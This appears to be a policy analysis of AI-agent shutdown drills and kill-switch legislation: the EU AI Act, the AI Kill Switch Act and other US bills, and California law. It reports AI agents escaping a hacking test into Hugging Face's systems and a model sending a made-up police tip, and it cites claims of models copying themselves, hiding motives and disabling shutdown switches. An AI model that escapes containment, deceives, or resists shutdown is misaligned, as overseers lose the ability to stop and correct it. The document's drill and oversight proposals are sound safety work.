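An operator can't tell from a "stopped" label whether everything has stopped. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill for telecommunications companies. An employee gives an agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a message waiting to go out and a queued account update, then withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials stopped working, any tasks the agent had passed on ended, and the logs recorded what happened.

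Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls a similar exercise a "stand-down drill". It argues that organisations must test agents working as a team, because OpenAI's agents did things together that a test of one agent could have missed.

On an evaluation platform, a drill might go as follows:

1. An observer sets up a server outside the platform that records the time of every request it receives.
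2. An operator starts 20 harmless runs and queues another 40. Each agent sends the server a numbered request every ten seconds.
3. One agent starts a background program that also sends requests. Another passes part of its work to a second agent, and a third schedules a message for later. The observer keeps a copy of one agent's access token.
4. At a time the observer chooses, a colleague who did not start the runs receives an alert and orders a stop.
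5. The observer notes the last request from each source, keeps trying the copied token and watches for newly started runs. Afterwards, the observer compares these records with the platform's own logs.

Suppose the colleague orders the stop at 10:00. The agents stop within 20 seconds, and the console shows that all runs have ended. But the background program continues until 10:02, the scheduled message arrives at 10:12, and the copied token works until 10:40, so full containment takes 40 minutes. The operators would then know to cancel scheduled actions and shorten the token's lifetime.

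The drill also tests people's permissions. On Hawk with its default settings, the colleague in step 4 could not stop someone else's job. It would be useful to repeat the drill on a weekend and with the login service switched off.

Harmless agents that follow instructions are a fairly easy test of a kill switch, since they don't hide programs or take over administrator accounts. For a harder test, operators could also tell an agent to keep working after the stop by any means it can find. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems, but using AI only where its out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. An agent told to resist a stop should therefore have no route to the internet.

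None of these proposals comes with published results. Tsipursky ends by asking which operator can show an independent record of a stopped task, including the delayed work that never ran as a result. The three US agencies recommend drills, and participants in NIST's workshop discussed tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident. Tabletop exercises are cheap and show whether people know who decides, but they can't reveal a background program that keeps running after the stop.

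### Four gaps in the guidance

The table compares what the documents ask for. A dash means that no specific rule is known.

| Document | Who may stop | How that person is authenticated | How fast | How to test the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC's blog post, May | A person chosen in advance | – | – | – |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May | Human overseers, with no named role | Signed commands in general | During the task | Regular tests of incident response |
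| IMDA | – | – | – | – |
| NCSC's interim advice, August | Named people or groups are responsible for the agents | – | Immediately | – |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October | Senior leaders decide on restarts | – | Rapidly | Drills, attacks on the controls and a check before restarting |
| Booth and co-authors, October | – | – | – | – |

The agencies' guidance is weakest on authentication. They give a lot of advice on verifying an agent's identity but very little on verifying the identity of the person who stops it. Operators can apply the usual rules for administrator accounts, but should also add an account that can only stop agents and that works without the main login service.

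"Immediately" and "rapidly" are also difficult to test. Platforms differ too much to share one time limit, but an operator could set its own limits, such as one minute to cut off the model and five minutes to end every sandbox, and run a drill to check whether it meets them. The operator should also time how long it takes to detect a problem. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and that nobody detected it for 72 days.

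The agencies have a chance to be more specific. The NCSC is working on its formal guidance, and MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering adding a part to its main incident-response guide to cover AI systems that cause harm through malfunctions or unintended actions.

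## Laws and bills that require a way to stop AI systems

A law could make this advice mandatory. But most existing laws and bills on stopping AI apply to released products, whereas the incidents of July 2026 happened during tests.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

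Article 14 does not cover a hacking test in a laboratory, for two reasons. A general-purpose model is not in itself a high-risk system, even if it is good at hacking. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market. That exemption would cover the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold, but the first reason would still apply.

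The exemption makes sense for ordinary product development, since a company can't know whether a stop button works until it has tested the system. But it rests on the assumption that laboratory tests have no effects outside the laboratory.

Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. A company that tries out a hiring tool on real applicants, for example, must follow Article 60. It needs a plan approved by the national authority that supervises such products, and it generally needs the applicants' informed consent. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, by six more. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

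If a serious incident occurs, the company must reduce the risk immediately. If it can't, it must end the test or suspend it until the risk is reduced. It also needs a procedure for promptly recalling the system. Under Article 76, the authority can also suspend or end the test, or order changes to it. The authority must give its reasons and explain how the company can challenge the decision.

This is close to the rule OpenAI adopted in August 2026, which requires a pause after a severe alert unless staff can show that the alert is false. However, Article 60 would probably not have applied to OpenAI's or AISI's tests. It covers only certain high-risk systems, and the Act defines real-world testing as trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Both organisations meant their agents to attack simulated or assigned targets. An agent that unexpectedly reaches the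 internet affects real people, but its operator has not set up a real-world test as the Act defines it.

Articles 14, 60 and 76 of the Act were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, to no later than December 2027 for most of them and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies that rely on these dates can confirm them in the current consolidated text. The dates matter little for a laboratory hacking test, because Article 14 would not cover it.

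### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems and would let the government order them to use it. It applies to companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

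These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would set the detailed rules through CISA. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

The homeland security secretary could order any of the shutdown actions after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, meaning one of the following:

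- someone or something sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- the system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the power as applying to deployed models that cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text is broader, because only the second ground requires any harm.

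The company would have to carry out an order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where possible and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the government would get no direct access to developers' servers, so the company's own staff would still have to stop the model.

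A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and no answer by that deadline would count as a refusal. A company that used its full 48 hours might therefore wait a week from the order for an answer. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling.

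Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue from its model, $20 million is about two weeks' revenue, so few companies of that size would want to keep defying an order.

An exception for technical defects could weaken the duty considerably. A defect that leads to a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency might avoid a penalty by repairing it four weeks later. By comparison, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's data within days of getting onto the internet.

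### Whether the bill would have reached OpenAI's test

The bill excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions. An agent that has broken out is arguably no longer in a controlled environment, so what it does next might not count as red-teaming. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could have argued that ExploitGym was still a structured test while its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

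The text fits the incident poorly, probably because it was drafted before the attack became public. According to IT Brew, Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, when Hugging Face had only just cut off the agents and had not yet made the attack public. The drafters presumably wanted to protect testers who deliberately provoke a model into resisting shutdown. That is a good aim, and they could limit the protection to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

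The separate duty to maintain a shutdown ability might still apply to models in the laboratory. The testing exclusion does not apply to this duty, and the definition of a covered system depends on the cost of its computing power and does not require that particular model to be on sale. Under that reading, OpenAI would have needed a way to shut down its expensive research models as well as its products, which could have shortened the ten days it took to find and stop every copy. CISA could settle the question in its rules.

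The bill would mostly not apply to outside testers. AISI is a government institute, and Irregular is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from a model. If either lost control of a test, the model's developer could cut off the tester's access to the model, but the bill would not require anyone to clean up the test machines, cancel queued runs or revoke copied credentials.

### The other federal bills

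The Stop Rogue AI Act would rely on standards. NIST would write guidance on listing every agent on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access at any time, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Rep. Mike Lawler's office, adds that NIST would have a year to write the guidance. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies and contractors would have to build them into how they buy and use agents.

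An AI developer with federal contracts might therefore have to keep a list of its agents. The wording of NIST's standards would determine whether that list included test agents. The sponsors do not describe any new government power to order a shutdown.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers to install a kill switch but let them decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy described the switch as a condition for selling an advanced model in the United States. If the bill's text matches that description, a model kept inside a laboratory might not need a switch.

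On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that Paul objected to regulating a whole industry in one day without hearing from the people in it. Kennedy thought that another study would only cause delay. He also saw a broader obstacle, saying, "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything."

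Two other bills deal more directly with AI laboratories. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would establish federal oversight of both the development and deployment of advanced AI. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the power in the AI Kill Switch Act, this one could be used before an incident. The standard is high, though, and an official might reasonably have decided that the break-in at Hugging Face, while serious, did not meet it.

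A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had safety rules in place. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with certain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Companies could be forced to dissolve, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Developers often learn that a model can subvert a shutdown only by testing it, and some would avoid testing if the results could expose them to these penalties. The law would therefore need to protect a laboratory that finds this ability, reports it and stops.

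| Bill | Who could order a stop | Would it cover a laboratory test? | Last known step in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | Not by emergency order, in most cases; the duty to have a shutdown ability might apply | Introduced in the House, 23 July |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | The organisation running the agents | Possibly, at agencies and federal contractors | Introduced in the House, 9 September |
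| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Unclear; Kennedy spoke of models for sale | Blocked in the Senate, 16 September; House bill of the same name introduced, 24 September |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent | Introduced in the House, July |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal agency | Yes, because it covers development | Introduced, 3 September |

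As of early December, none of these bills is known to have passed either chamber. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not become law.

### California

California came close to requiring developers to be able to shut down certain AI models, including during laboratory tests. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, applied to models that needed very large amounts of computing power and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model or its derivatives under the developer's control, whether or not customers were using them. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown.

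The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run a model. In a test like OpenAI's, this could have provided a second way to stop the agents if the developer's own controls had failed.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings. That criticism is fair for products, but a hacking test is risky from the start because the operator has removed safeguards, so a rule that applies before release has an advantage there.

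A narrower California law, signed in 2025, requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents but gives nobody the power to order a shutdown. For example, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. This exclusion is better drafted than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, because a developer that tests a model's hacking skills and finds it deceiving the monitoring staff would have a weaker excuse for not reporting it.

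On 18 September 2026, California's governor issued an order asking for recommendations on emergency shutoffs and on independent checks that they work. This request does not oblige any developer to install a shutoff. The emphasis on checking is welcome because organisations often have no tested way to stop an agent. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% had no tested ability to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had predicted.

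### Perez's study of 1,213 incidents

Perez's *The Law of Stop* argues for putting the power to stop AI into law. Perez coded 1,213 incidents and found that about 80% had no usable stop. Perez argues that the missing element was usually legal authority, not a technical means of stopping the system.

Incident reports usually describe the harm in detail but give less information about who was entitled to intervene, so a coder may have to infer this from what the report leaves out. Cases in which somebody stopped a system early are also less likely to become reported incidents. The true share of malfunctions without a usable stop could therefore be well below 80%. Coders could also disagree about whether a stop button is "usable" if it works but nobody thinks to press it.

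A lack of legal authority was not the main problem for the operators in July. OpenAI's on-call staff could apparently have ended the evaluation on 27 June but advised against doing so. Nobody was watching Irregular's test environments. Perez's argument fits the victims better, since Hugging Face had no authority over the Modal container the agents were working from.

The AI Kill Switch Act does not give victims of an attack a right to demand that a hosting company or developer investigate and stop it within a set time, though a law could do so. Under the Act, a victim could only try to persuade the homeland security secretary to act, which would probably be too slow for a company whose data an agent is copying.

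### Objections to mandatory shutdown powers

Critics worry that shutting down a widely used model would interrupt hospitals, banks and other services that depend on it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that workflows could fail overnight, and that a switch used too aggressively or without clear standards could cause economic harm. Smaller companies that rely on a single model would be especially exposed.

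The AI Kill Switch Act applies only to large developers and requires orders to be proportionate and officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. In many emergencies, blocking one account or disabling one capability would be enough. However, the bill does not guarantee that a backup will be ready when customers need it, so they would have to prepare their own.

The objection is much weaker against a power to stop tests, because customers do not depend on a hacking evaluation. This is true only if the order stops the test runs and leaves the model available to customers.

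A second difficulty is that a developer may not control every copy of its model. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that tracks agents, compared using a universal switch to shutting down the internet worldwide. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them from everyone who downloaded them.

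Models may also resist being shut down. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch.

In his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu replies that closed-weight models are already carrying out unauthorized hacks. Developers keep the weights of these models to themselves, so they can usually stop the models. This reply is strong for the July incidents, in which the models ran on machines the developers controlled, but it would be weak if a model had copied its weights to someone else's computers. The bill treats unauthorized access to the weights as grounds for an emergency order, but by the time officials issued one, the developer might no longer be able to carry it out. The possibility of such copying is therefore a reason to stop a suspicious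 test early.

Officials could also abuse the power to stop AI systems, for example to punish a company that had criticised the government. Kennedy's bill avoids this by leaving the switch with developers. But a developer left to decide alone may hesitate to stop a profitable product or an important test, as OpenAI's delays suggest.

Lieu and Moran rely on consultation, a report to Congress and court review as safeguards. These are useful but slow, and the first appeal goes back to the official who gave the order. The grounds for an order are also broad. Under a literal reading, a loss-of-control scenario could include a customer-service agent that pursues a harmless goal its operator did not intend. Limiting this ground to conduct that creates a serious risk to others would leave much less room for abuse.

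Even without the bill, officials can restrict AI models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had recently used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models. Congress did not design these controls for emergencies, and a dedicated law could at least specify the grounds for a restriction and how it would be reviewed.

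### Authenticating an order to stop

Neither the EU AI Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act specifies how to authenticate an order to stop. The closest provision in the EU Act is Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use or performance. A stop button that anyone could press would probably violate this requirement, but the article does not specify how a system should recognise an authorised person. The sponsors' descriptions of the Stop Rogue AI Act cover the identity of agents and their builders, but not of whoever revokes an agent's access.

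Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the gap could lead a developer to obey a forged order or delay acting on a genuine one. Suppose a developer receives an email at 2:00 on a Sunday morning, apparently from the homeland security secretary, ordering it to shut down its main model. If the email is forged and the night staff obey, an attacker has cut off millions of customers without breaking into anything. If it is genuine and the staff take until Monday to find someone who can confirm it, the company risks a large fine and the emergency continues.

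A procedure for verifying shutdown orders would be easy to set up before an emergency. Each company could register a contact who answers at any hour, and the department could sign its orders cryptographically and confirm them by calling a number agreed in advance. The joint guidance of May 2026 already recommends signed commands for agents. CISA would have 180 days after the bill became law to publish voluntary shutdown standards, which could include this procedure. But the procedure belongs in the binding rules, because a company can't safely refuse a forged order unless it knows how to recognize a real one.

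The bill also requires the technical ability to stop a model, but it does not specify who must hold the credential for doing so. A developer could satisfy that wording with a shutdown command that only one engineer is allowed to run.
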